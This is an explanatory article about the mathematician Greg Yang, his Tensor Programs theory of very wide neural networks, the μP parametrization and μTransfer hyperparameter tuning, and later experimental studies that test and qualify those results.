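# Greg Yang on mathematics, the scaling of neural networks and the path to AGI

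## Who is Greg Yang, and what does he mean by a "theory of everything"?

Greg Yang is a mathematician who studies artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other modern AI systems. His best-known theorems describe what happens to these networks as they grow very large, and he used them to develop a method that helps engineers train the largest ones. In July 2023, as a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, he announced a more ambitious project to develop a "theory of everything" for large neural networks.

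Yang has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science from Harvard, where the geometer Shing-Tung Yau and the computer scientist Alexander Rush advised him, according to *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in large scale deep learning* (Yang, 2023), the abstract of a seminar talk. He took time off from his studies and taught himself mathematics from textbooks. At xAI's launch discussion, he recalled that his goal was to be able to talk with any mathematician for half an hour and understand their contributions (automatic transcript, Readwise). He then spent five and a half years at Microsoft Research, which he left in May 2023, according to Search Engine Journal, and two months later he was among xAI's twelve founding members. On 20 January 2026 he announced that he was stepping down to become an informal adviser (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Musk's SpaceX took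 over xAI the following month, and in May Musk said that xAI would no longer be a separate company and would be called SpaceXAI, according to *xAI*, a Chinese news page from DoNews.

### What grows when a network grows

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The network in a language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. A network is made up of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as "replace anything negative with zero". A layer therefore produces φ(Wx), where x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W is the table of weights and φ is the rule. "Deep learning" means training networks with many such layers.

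The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million weights between them, one for every pair of units. With 10,000 units each, they have a hundred million.

Nobody sets these weights by hand. In the notation of the lecture *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, a network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers together. Training means tuning θ until the function fits a large stock of examples, and the learning algorithm is the procedure that does the tuning. The usual procedure measures the network's error on some examples, works out how that error would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces it:

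new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the error)

The factor η is the learning rate. If it is too large, the weights overshoot and training can break down; if it is too small, training wastes computing time that may cost millions of dollars.

The weights also need starting values, and choosing them is called initialization. Engineers normally draw them at random, but how large they should be depends on the network's width. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs, each of size about 1, by independent random weights and adds up the results. If the weights have typical size s and are as likely to be negative as positive, many of the terms cancel, and the total is roughly s√n. If the layer is made a hundred times wider and s stays the same, the total becomes ten times bigger, so starting weights that suit a narrow network can be bad for a wide one.

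The learning rate and the size of the initial weights are both hyperparameters, settings that engineers choose before training begins. On a small network, they can find good values by trial and error. Scaling means making a network bigger, usually with more data and computing power as well. This rules out trial and error, because the largest networks are, as Yang puts it, "too expensive to train more than once". Engineers then need to know in advance how the right settings change with size, and a mathematical theory might help them predict this.

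### The launch post and the two aims

xAI announced itself on 12 July 2023, and Yang posted about it on Twitter the same day. The mathematics of deep learning, he wrote in the post, which Digital Trends' *Elon Musk’s new AI company aims to ‘understand the universe’* (2023) quotes, has depth and beauty and is "unreasonably effective". The work of finding a "theory of everything" for large networks, he went on, "will be central to taking AI to the next level". Then he turned the thought round. "Conversely", he wrote, this AI will enable everyone to understand "our mathematical universe in ways unimaginable before". He also invited mathematicians and theorists to write to him, so the post was partly a recruiting notice.

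"Unreasonably effective" alludes to the physicist Eugene Wigner's well-known 1960 essay on the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in the natural sciences. Wigner asked why equations that mathematicians had devised for their own reasons fit nature so well. Yang applies the puzzle to neural networks, and he has also used the phrase in the titles of his talks.

In the post, Yang predicts that mathematics will improve AI and that the improved AI will deepen people's understanding of mathematics. Either prediction could come true without the other. Engineers might, for example, build an AI by trial and error, without any theory, and find that it is a superb mathematician. Yang would then be right that AI can advance mathematics but wrong that AI needs mathematics to improve. An AI's success at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that mathematics will improve AI.

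Yang describes the theory's purpose more specifically on his homepage than in the post, where "the next level" could mean almost anything. In a copy of the homepage that dates from his time at xAI and is hosted on another site, he writes that his ultimate goal is a theory of everything for large-scale deep learning. He wants it to show the optimal way to scale neural networks and to provide an understanding of them robust enough to guide work on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend).

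Yang's work so far is much closer to the scaling aim than to the safety aim. Several of the papers he lists on the same page are about scaling, and this work has produced a practical procedure for tuning a small network and copying the settings to a large one. He names no result on safety. The papers cover how very wide or very deep networks behave, how much they learn and how to tune them, but he does not explain how understanding these things would help anyone tell whether a model is honest, for example, or whether it will accept correction. He uses the word "ultimately" when he states the goal, so he is describing what he hopes to achieve eventually.

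Yang's framework, Tensor Programs, is a formal language for the computations inside neural networks. On his homepage, he says that it can express practically any computation in deep learning and that it unifies several earlier theories, each of which covered part of the subject. "Everything" thus means that a single body of mathematics would cover networks of every design, replacing a separate analysis for each. It does not imply that the theory would explain everything a trained network does, such as why a chatbot gave one answer and not another.

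### Useful, central or indispensable?

Four months after the launch, Yang put the case to mathematicians in stronger terms. On 13 November 2023 he spoke at the Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto. In the abstract for that talk, *The unreasonable effectiveness of (nonlinear) random matrix theory in artificial intelligence* (Yang, 2023), he wrote that many key mathematical questions remained open, and that in this area mathematicians "have direct control over the future of intelligence". In the abstract for his July seminar talk, he had said only that the answers to certain questions would have an "incredible impact on the future of AI".

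Control is much more than impact. A theorem affects AI only if someone can turn it into a rule for building or training networks, the rule beats what engineers already do, and a company with enough computers adopts it. Yang can cite one case that met all these conditions. He wrote in the Fields abstract that his tuning method had become a critical component of the most advanced AI systems, including xAI's own model, Grok. Even in that case, the mathematicians supplied a tool, and other people decided what to build with it. The fairest reading of the line is probably as an invitation to an audience that seldom hears that its work matters to industry.

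Statements like these make it easy to confuse three claims of very different strength: that a mathematical theory of networks is useful, that it is central to progress, and that AGI is impossible without it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. One good tool derived from the theory is enough to show that it is useful. Showing that it is central requires comparing it with the other things that improve AI, above all computing power and data. The claim of impossibility is the most vulnerable, because a single AGI that engineers built by trial and error would refute it.

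Yang has called theory useful, in talk abstracts and on his homepage, and central, in the launch post. He does not say there that AGI is impossible without it, nor in his remarks at xAI's launch discussion on 14 July 2023, though he may have said something stronger in his many posts on X. At the launch discussion he said that people were approaching AGI, and that the science and mathematics of neural networks felt like physics at the turn of the twentieth century, when quantum physics and general relativity were about to transform it. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, reported this as a comparison with the state of AI development in general. In the transcript on Readwise, the comparison is only with the theory, which Yang presents as young and full of promise. If, as he says, people are already approaching AGI while the theory is at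 such an early stage, AGI can hardly depend on completing the theory.

The remaining claim to test is that theory is central, which Yang asserts without arguing for it. Some of his fellow founders emphasized other factors in the same discussion. Igor Babuschkin, who had come from DeepMind and OpenAI, said that the amount of computing power per researcher had been a really important indicator of whether a project would succeed. Another speaker called the quality of the training data immensely important. A defender of Yang could answer that theory helps people decide how to use computing power, and the founders did say something similar. They expected to rely less on "brute force" as they came to understand the problem better, according to a summary that the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces and credits to the company. Finding out how much computing power a better theory saves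 would require measurement.

### A theory of networks, and a speculation about physics

In physics, a "theory of everything" is a single theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. Some coverage took Yang to mean this. In Techopedia's *x.AI (xAI)*, Margaret Rouse wrote that he had hinted that xAI would explore the relationship between deep neural networks and the physicists' theory. She then described a 2020 proposal by the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin that the universe is fundamentally a neural network, and concluded that, by this logic, xAI's network would mimic how the universe works.

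Nothing in the launch post supports this reading. Yang wrote of a theory of everything "for large neural networks", and Fortune (2023) included that phrase in its report. Rouse's own entry gives the mistaken reading but includes the qualifying phrase a few paragraphs later, when it ends by relaying Yang's invitation to theorists.

Still, the mistake is easy to understand. xAI's website gave the company's goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", and Yang's post ends with a reference to a mathematical universe. Two days after the post, in the launch discussion, he also brought up the physicists' theory of everything. The transcript does not label the speaker of that passage, but the summary credited to xAI attributes to Yang the suggestion that the company's mathematics could open new perspectives on the theory.

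Yang began his reasoning with a simplified neural network, in which the rule φ is removed from every layer. The network then only multiplies by one table of weights after another, and before training those weights are random. Large tables of random numbers are the subject of random matrix theory, a mature branch of mathematics that owes much to Wigner's work in the 1950s on the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Yang said this theory has many connections with gauge theory, the framework physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. In some gauge theories the basic quantities are square tables of numbers, and the equations become simpler as the tables grow, much as Yang's equations do when a network becomes very wide. He suggested that a better mathematical understanding of networks might therefore offer new perspectives on old questions in physics, including quantum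 gravity, the unsolved problem of describing gravity in quantum terms.

The link between networks and random matrices is solid. In one of the papers on his homepage, Yang derives two classical laws of random matrix theory as special cases of his results about wide networks. The link to physics is less certain, because random matrices turn up in many subjects that have little else in common, and two subjects can share a piece of mathematics without either one helping to explain the other. Yang told the listeners that this link was "all speculative right now" and that he saw some patterns but had nothing concrete to say.

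## How does his theory describe a very wide neural network?

Yang's theory rests on the fact that large collections of random things are easier to predict than small ones. One roll of a die can give anything from 1 to 6, but the average of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly fall between 3.45 and 3.55. This is an example of the law of large numbers, by which the average of n independent draws approaches a fixed value as n grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The central limit theorem applies to sums of random terms that average out to zero. The sum of n such terms, divided by √n, approaches a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) as n grows, almost regardless of how the separate terms behave.

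Each unit in a wide layer with random starting weights computes such a sum, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If the weights have typical size 1/√n, then by the central limit theorem h is a draw from a bell curve whose variance is the average of the squares x₁², x₂² and so on. This average runs over n units, so by the law of large numbers it settles on a fixed number as n grows. Every unit has its own random weights, so the sums across the layer look like independent draws from the same bell curve. The rule φ turns that curve into another distribution, and the same argument applies to the next layer. If the layer is wide enough, one can therefore predict what share of its units will land between 1 and 2, though not the value of any particular unit.

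In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) replace the list x of n numbers in a layer with a single random variable, Zˣ, which describes how the numbers are distributed. Any average over the units becomes an expected value of Zˣ.

After one training step, the terms of the sum are no longer independent. To work out the slopes, the usual procedure sends error signals backwards through the same table of weights W that carried the numbers forward, so the numbers that enter a layer come to depend on that layer's own weights. Yang and Hu work through a simple case, in which a list z goes backwards through W and then forwards again. The result for unit i includes zᵢ times the sum of n squared weights. Each square averages 1/n, so the sum approaches 1 as n grows, and the result contains a complete copy of zᵢ plus the bell-curve noise. Leaving out this copy gives the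 wrong limit. Every training step adds more such terms, and there are soon too many to track by hand.

### Tensor Programs and the Master Theorem

Yang's answer was to automate the bookkeeping. A Tensor Program starts from random n × n tables of weights, some random lists of n numbers and some single numbers. Each line of the program then produces something new in one of three ways:

- It multiplies a list by one of the tables, or by the same table with its rows and columns swapped.
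- It applies a function to one or more lists, entry by entry.
- It averages such a function over all n entries, which gives a single number.

These instructions can express an entire training run. Multiplication and φ carry an input forward, and multiplication by the swapped tables carries the error signals back. No instruction changes a table, but the program can keep the starting table and handle each update separately, because an update consists only of lists the program has already computed.

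The Master Theorem gives the limit of any such program. For any lists h¹, …, hᵏ in the program and any reasonably well-behaved function ψ,

average of ψ(h¹, …, hᵏ) over the n entries → expected value of ψ(Z¹, …, Zᵏ)

as n goes to infinity. Fixed rules build each Z from the earlier ones, line by line, including the correction for weights that the program uses in both directions. The network's output after, say, 50 steps of training is one of the program's single numbers, so it also approaches a definite value.

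Most of the 2020 paper deals with plain fully connected networks trained with the simple slope rule (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD). In *Tensor Programs IVb*, Yang and Littwin (2023) extended the theory to Adam, an optimizer commonly used for language models, and gave the limits for any architecture that the Tensor Programs language can express. They had to add a new kind of instruction to the language because Adam rescales each weight's slope separately. Their proofs require smooth functions, which excludes the popular rule "replace anything negative with zero" because its slope jumps at zero, but they expect the theorems to hold for it too.

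This is the generality Yang has in mind when he speaks of a "theory of everything". The theorem guarantees that a limit exists and gives a recipe for it, but following the recipe can take an enormous amount of computation. Yang and Hu explain that even when φ is a simple polynomial, the computation needed to find the exact limit grows at least exponentially with the number of training steps. For their experiments on real data, they therefore used networks with one hidden layer and no φ. Computing the infinitely wide version of a chatbot this way is impractical, but the theory is useful for working out which quantities grow, shrink or stay the same as a network widens.

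### Two kinds of limit

An infinitely wide network's behavior depends on its parametrization, which is the rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with width. Yang and Hu study all the rules in which these settings scale as powers of the width. If the learning rate shrinks too slowly, the numbers inside the network grow without bound, and they call the rule unstable. If it shrinks too fast, the network's output never changes, and they call the rule trivial, so the interesting rules lie between these two extremes.

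One of them leads to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues described in 2018. Here the representations, meaning the numbers that the hidden layers produce for a given input, stay as they were before training. It seems odd that a network could learn anything under this condition. The explanation is that each unit does move, by about 1/√n, and the output adds up all n units with weights that are also about 1/√n. The movements line up with the weights, so the total change in the output is about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. The network's answer shifts by a visible amount while no single unit moves noticeably. Training then follows a simple formula:

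new f(x) = old f(x) − η × K(x, x′) × (slope of the error at x′)

where x′ is the training example and K is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. The network's design and its random starting point determine K before the network sees any data. Training can change the answers, but it can't change which inputs the network treats as alike.

In a feature-learning limit, by contrast, the representations change by an amount that does not vanish as the network widens. The main example is the limit of the maximal update parametrization (μP), in which every layer learns as much as it can without diverging.

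Yang and Hu proved that every stable, nontrivial rule in their class leads to either a feature-learning limit or a kernel limit, never both. In a network of width n, training changes the last hidden layer by about n⁻ʳ. If r is zero, the network learns features; if r is positive, it follows the kernel formula. If r were negative, the change would blow up as the width grew. The result is substantive because it excludes some dynamics that theorists might have expected, such as a kernel formula with higher-order corrections. It assumes fully connected layers, SGD, and either the S-shaped function tanh or a smoothed version of the "replace negatives with zero" rule. Without the nonlinear function φ, the dichotomy can fail. For example, a network with one hidden layer that trains only its first layer belongs to both kinds. Yang and Littwin later proved a similar dichotomy for Adam, with a nonlinear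 formula in place of the kernel.

The difference matters most for pretraining, where engineers train a network on one large task so that others can reuse what it has learned. In the NTK limit, the representations are the same as those of an untrained network, so there is nothing to reuse. Yang and Hu called this a "fatal weakness" of the NTK theory as a model of real networks.

To show the effect, they used Word2Vec, an early method of language pretraining that turns each word into a list of numbers. They trained it on text from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia and tested it on analogies such as "what is to queen as man is to woman?" The program subtracts the list for "woman" from the list for "man", adds the list for "queen" and picks the word that best fits the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on a smaller dataset (text8) and a larger one (fil9).

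| Network | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256, μP | 41.58 | 54.24 |
| Width 1,024, μP | 42.56 | 55.69 |
| Infinite width, μP limit | 43.31 | 56.45 |
| Infinite width, NTK limit | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The NTK network's zeros follow directly from the mathematics. With random representations, it in effect picks a word at random from a vocabulary of 71,291 or 142,276. Yang and Hu chose this task because it depends on learned features, so the experiment can't show how much the weakness matters elsewhere. Their test on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, was fairer. A network must recognize a character after seeing one example, but it keeps its last layer after pretraining, so the NTK limit has a chance of doing well. The μP limit still did much better. The other rows of the table are perhaps more informative, because they show the μP networks' scores climbing towards the limit's as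 the networks get wider.

Yang and Hu also showed that the usual default settings, which theorists call the standard parametrization, lead to a kernel limit under SGD. Real networks may still learn features under these settings, since their width is finite. Yang and Littwin note that with Adam, however, and a learning rate that shrinks like 1/n, even the standard parametrization learns features. They suggest that this may be one reason for Adam's success.

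### How the settings must change with width

The rule for μP follows from requiring that, at any width, each unit's total start at a size of about 1 and a training step be able to change it by about 1. Smaller changes would shrink toward zero as the network widens, and larger ones would grow without limit.

Each neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a random starting weight. If the weights have size s, the total is about s√n, so s must shrink like 1/√n to keep the total from growing with n.

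Updates behave differently, because they don't cancel. The slope for the weight between input j and a given unit is g × xⱼ, where g is the error signal at that unit. Adam divides each slope by a running measure of its size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the slope's size. On the first step it uses little more than the slope's sign, so weights for positive inputs move one way and weights for negative inputs move the other. When the same input comes through again, every product of weight change and input has the same sign. The n products add up to about ηn, so η must shrink in proportion to 1/n.

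Suppose an engineer has tuned a network of width 256 and found that 0.004 is the best learning rate for its hidden layers. The first step changes each unit's total by about 256 × 0.004, or roughly 1. At width 4,096 the same rate would change it by about 16. The new network is 16 times as wide, so the rate should be 16 times smaller:

0.004 × 256 / 4,096 = 0.00025

This rate again gives a change of about 1. An engineer who considered only the starting weights would divide by √16 = 4 and choose 0.001, which gives a change of about 4.

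The argument assumes that updates align with later inputs, which is exactly true only when the network trains on one example and then receives the same example again. In practice, each update averages over a batch of examples. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, checked the assumption on networks of width 300 that classify small photographs. An update to a layer of that width could act in up to 300 independent directions, but by their measure it effectively used fewer than 10, even with large batches. It also stayed well aligned with the layer's inputs.

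Input and output layers need different rules. The table shows the scalings that *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) lists for Adam with weight decay, a common variant of Adam. "Constant" means that the setting does not change with width.

| Layer | Starting weights, standard | Starting weights, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
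| Input | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/√n | constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |

The input layer sums over the entries of the data, whose number stays fixed as the network widens, so its sums don't grow with width. The output layer sums over n units, and its starting weights must be smaller than those of a hidden layer. At first these weights are unrelated to the values they multiply, and the products mostly cancel. Training then pushes those values in the direction of the output weights, so the sum becomes about n times the size of a typical product. Starting weights of size 1/√n would therefore make the output grow like √n, while weights of size 1/n keep it at about 1. With these smaller weights, a very wide μP network outputs almost exactly zero for every input before training. Yang and Hu proved that every feature-learning limit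 in their class must start this way.

The 1/n rule for hidden layers applies to Adam. Under SGD, their learning rate stays constant as the width n grows, because in μP the gradients already shrink like 1/n.

Yang and colleagues replaced this set of rules with a single condition. Call the number of inputs to a layer its fan-in and the number of outputs its fan-out. The spectral norm of a table of weights is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a list of numbers, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Both the weights and each update to them should have a spectral norm that scales like

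√(fan-out / fan-in)

A list of m numbers of size about 1 has length about √m, so a layer must turn a list of length √(fan-in) into one of length √(fan-out). For a hidden layer with equal fan-in and fan-out, the norm should therefore stay constant as the width n grows. A random table with entries of size 1/√n meets this condition, and so does an aligned update with entries of only 1/n. At width 4,096, the update's entries are 64 times smaller than the starting weights but have a comparable effect. People sometimes say that the weights of a wide network barely move in training, which is true if they measure the change by individual entries but not if they measure it by the norm.

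Yang and colleagues derived the condition for SGD using elementary linear algebra and proved that it is equivalent to μP. Engineers can therefore understand and apply the most practical result of Yang's theory without the Master Theorem. This weakens the case that the full theory is necessary, but doesn't make it redundant. Yang and Hu found μP using Tensor Programs, and extending the spectral argument to Adam still relies on a fact from Tensor Programs about the structure of slopes. The elementary argument also assumes that various terms don't happen to cancel, whereas the Master Theorem proves what the limit is.

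### What the theorems assume and leave out

The theorems fix the number of training steps and let the width go to infinity, whereas engineers fix the width and train for many steps. The error at a given width may grow as training goes on, and the theorems give no practical bound on this growth. A network of width 4,096 might follow its limit closely for 100 steps and drift away from it by step 100,000. Yang and Hu defend fixing the number of steps by citing evidence that, for a given computing budget, it is better to train a larger model for a shorter time. This makes short training more relevant, but the shorter run can still take a very large number of steps.

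Yang and Littwin proved that the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide should be about 10 times closer to the limit. The result holds only for sufficiently large n and comes without explicit constants, so experiments are needed to determine whether 1,000 units are enough. In the Word2Vec test, quadrupling the width cut the distance to the limit from 1.73 to 0.75 percentage points on text8 and from 2.21 to 0.76 on fil9. That is slightly faster than the theoretical rate, but two widths are very little evidence.

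More recently, Ma and colleagues trained networks to predict the properties of other networks from their weights. When the networks being studied used μP, the predictions remained reliable for networks up to 42 times as wide as those in the training set. The predictions were much less reliable for networks with standard scaling. This suggests that μP networks of quite different finite widths resemble one another, at least for the fairly simple architectures in these experiments.

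The theorems also don't establish how good the trained model will be. "Maximal" refers to the size of the updates, not the quality of the answers. The μP limit scored best in the Word2Vec test, but no theorem guarantees that a wider network, or one that learns more features, will make fewer mistakes. The theory takes the training data as given, so an engineer can't use it to decide which texts to collect or how many. It also only partly determines the learning rate. In the example above, it gives the factor of 16 between the two rates, but someone still has to find the 0.004 by trial and error on the small network.

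## Does the theory help people train large models?

Tuning a small network helps engineers train a large one only if the best settings stay the same as the network grows, or change in a predictable way. Yang's theory has had its main practical success with this problem. In slides on *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues compare large models to the Manhattan Project and the space program, where each test was so expensive that people had to do extensive calculations first.

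### The Optimal Scaling Thesis

In the abstract for his July 2023 seminar talk, Yang describes his tuning method as one instance of a broader principle he calls the Optimal Scaling Thesis. The thesis connects infinite-size limits, for various notions of "size", to the best design of large models in practice. Roughly, finding the right limit shows how to scale a real network. In a fuller version of the abstract, Yang calls this a way for theory to "reliably guide the future of AI".

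*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, uses a toy example to explain why a limit should help. Suppose someone adds up n random numbers of typical size 1, as likely to be negative as positive, and multiplies the total by a factor c. The total's typical size is about √n. If the best result has a typical size of 2, the best c is 0.2 when n is 100 and 0.02 when n is 10,000. Copying 0.2 to the larger problem would make the result ten times too big. But if c is written as α/√n, the best α is 2 in both cases. As n grows, the score for each α approaches a fixed value, and so does the best α. In a network, n is the width, c is a hyperparameter such as the learning rate, and the score is the error after training. Switching to μP is like switching from c to α.

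For transfer to work, engineers must rescale all the relevant settings together. If they scale one layer's learning rate wrongly, the best values of the other settings shift to compensate. The network must also learn features in the limit. Yang and his co-authors argue that a kernel limit, such as that of the standard parametrization under SGD, does not allow transfer.

Even with the right limit, the method is useful only if the best settings converge faster than the error does as networks get wider. The small network has to be wide enough that its best settings have stopped changing with width, but if its error had stopped changing too, nobody would need the large network. Experiments show that the settings often do converge faster, but *Tensor Programs V* doesn't explain why and calls this a theoretical puzzle.

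Soufiane Hayou gave the first proof of transfer in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025). He showed that under μP, after any given number of training steps, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as the width grows. His proof covers only networks without the nonlinear rule φ. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) also mentions a partial explanation by Lorenzo Noci and colleagues, who found that under μP the sharpness of the error landscape, which limits how large a step training can safely take, stays very consistent across widths. For realistic networks, the evidence for transfer still comes from experiments.

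### The founding experiments

The procedure, called μTransfer, is to set up the large model in μP, tune a smaller version of it, and copy the smaller model's settings to the large one. Yang and Edward Hu tested it with colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI, including Igor Babuschkin, who later co-founded xAI with Yang.

Their most carefully controlled test was a small one, on translation from German to English. They gave two methods the same amount of computation and repeated each search 25 times. When they tuned the full model of 40 million parameters (adjustable numbers) directly, they could try five combinations of settings. With μTransfer, they could try 64 on a 4-million-parameter version and copy the best to the full model. The median translation score was 35.33 with μTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The 25th percentile was 35.27 with μTransfer and 33.62 with direct tuning, so the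 main gain was in reliability. When they copied settings between the same two sizes without μP, training broke down.

They then tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, using a version with 13 million. They tried 256 combinations of settings, which together took about as much compute as one full training run of BERT-large. The error on held-out text fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683, and accuracy on a test of logical inference rose from 86.3% to 87.0%.

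The largest experiment used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The small model had the same depth but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, which left it with about 40 million parameters. The team trained it 467 times on a total of about 3.3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while the large model trained once on 300 billion. Computing cost is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the tuning cost about

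(40 million × 3.3 trillion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 7%

of the large model's training. This 7% is the cost of the search alone, and the large model still needed its full training run.

The table compares the result with OpenAI's original models and with a new run of the 6.7-billion-parameter model under the original settings. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict a passage's last word. Both scores are percentages of correct answers.

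| Test | μTransfer, 6.7 billion | New run, 6.7 billion | Original, 6.7 billion | Original, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |

On most tests the tuned model did about as well as the one twice its size. In his talk abstract, Yang adds that this is true "with some asterisks". He doesn't list them there, but the paper discloses three differences between the models:

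- The tuned model used relative attention, which tracks how far apart two words are, while the others used absolute positions. The team meant to use relative attention in the new run as well and discovered the mistake only after finishing the experiments.
- The tuned model kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit. They could not afford to repeat the comparison run at that precision.
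- The tuned model's learning rate fell in a straight line, while the original's followed a cosine curve. This difference is partly a product of the method, because the team found on the small model that the straight line worked better.

This experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from μTransfer and how much from the different attention or arithmetic. It also doesn't show that the copied settings were best for the large model, because the team never tried alternatives at that size.

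### Where transfer held and where it failed

In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) trained language models of several sizes, tried a range of learning rates at each size, and checked whether the best rate stayed the same.

Without μP, the best learning rate fell by a factor of four each time Lingle made the network four times as wide. At width 2,048, the rate that had been best at width 128 gave an error of 7.25, while the best rate he tried gave 2.74. With μP, the engineer picks a base rate on the small model, and μP rescales it for each layer. The same base rate was best at 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters. However, these runs used only three base rates, each four times the last, and at 10 billion parameters the top two were almost tied (2.167 and 2.169). When Lingle tried more closely spaced base rates, the best one drifted slightly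 with width.

Transfer also worked with most of the changes Lingle made to smaller models, including different activation functions, a cosine schedule, and batches four times smaller or larger. It failed in several common setups. One had trainable scaling factors in its normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network at a steady size. Another used the standard scale for attention, though transfer returned when he used 32-bit arithmetic and averaged over three runs. The usual form of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also prevented transfer from the smallest model. An engineer can't assume that μP will work with every standard component of a modern language model.

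### Why does it work?

The failure with weight decay turned out to be important. The 1/n rule for hidden layers assumes that a layer's weight updates align with its later inputs. Yang and his co-authors had found good alignment in small image classifiers in their work on the spectral condition. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured alignment in language models and found that μP's assumptions about it held only briefly, at the start of training.

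They trace the problem to batch size. Each update combines contributions from every token in a batch. A token's own contribution aligns with it, but the other contributions act partly as noise. In their experiments a batch held about a million tokens, while no layer had more than 6,144 inputs, so the noise could outweigh the signal. Early in training the tokens push the weights in similar directions, which keeps the alignment high for a while. Once it drops, a wide network needs updates about as large, relative to its weights, as a narrow network does, but μP makes them smaller.

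Weight decay can correct this. Over a long run, decay comes to shrink the weights as fast as the updates grow them, and the relative size of an update then depends only on η × λ, the learning rate times the strength of the decay. Suppose a network becomes 16 times wider and μP divides η by 16. With the usual decay setting, λ stays the same and the relative updates remain too small. With "independent" weight decay, λ becomes 16 times larger, so the product doesn't change and the effect of μP's reduction gradually disappears. Kosson and colleagues found good transfer with independent decay and poor transfer with the usual kind, and concluded that μP mainly acts as an extra warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. Replacing μP's scaling with a suitable warmup schedule gave similar transfer, although the schedule could require tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning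 rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research in which μTransfer worked mainly early in training and needed changes to weight decay to last longer.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) looked for the part of μP that matters most. They identified four differences between μP and the standard parametrization and trained models with all 16 combinations. The learning rate of the embedding layer accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This layer, which turns each token into a list of n numbers, is the model's input layer, so its learning rate doesn't need to shrink with width. Transfer became about as good as in μP when they kept that rate constant in the standard parametrization, and the instabilities returned when they shrank it in μP.

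This finding is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. In Kalra and Barkeshli's version of the standard parametrization, every layer's learning rate already shrinks like 1/n, so their experiments do not test whether hidden layers need that rule. The constant rate for embeddings is itself part of μP, and *Tensor Programs V* had warned that embeddings would hardly learn if engineers only reduced the overall learning rate. Still, the other three changes seem to matter little in practice, so engineers can get most of the benefit from a simpler recipe.

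The result from Kosson and colleagues is a more serious challenge, because it concerns the reasoning behind the 1/n rule. It is compatible with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding, since they kept η × λ constant across widths in all their setups, as Kosson and colleagues recommend. Together, the two findings suggest that μP gives good settings, but partly for reasons other than those its derivation relies on. They support the method more strongly than they support the Optimal Scaling Thesis, which holds that the settings are right because of the infinite limit.

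### Depth and model growth

If the thesis applies to size in general, it should also apply to depth. Most deep networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked how the size of these additions and the learning rate should change with the number of blocks, L.

For blocks with a single layer, they found a unique best rule, which they named Depth-μP. It multiplies each block's output by a constant over √L, where L is the number of blocks, and, with Adam, divides the learning rate by √L. With 100 blocks, each random starting contribution is about 1/10 in size. These contributions partly cancel, so their sum is about √100 × 1/10 = 1. Training changes each block's contribution by only about 1/100, but these changes point in the same direction, so they also add up to about 1. Other scalings make the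 network blow up, stop it from learning, or lead to a limit that lacks what they call feature diversity, because neighboring layers do almost the same thing. With Depth-μP, they trained networks with thousands of blocks and showed that settings transferred from shallow networks to deep ones.

Depth-μP has a limitation when each block contains two or more layers, as in a transformer, the design behind modern language models. When two layers in a block change, part of the effect comes from each change separately and part from the two changes acting together. Under Depth-μP, the joint part in each block is about 1/√L × 1/√L × 1/√L, which adds up to about 1/√L over L blocks. This total vanishes as the network gets deeper, so the layers lose the ability to learn in combination. Yang and colleagues showed that no rule of this type can avoid the problem while preserving feature diversity. In their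 experiments, including some with a transformer, the best settings shifted with depth.

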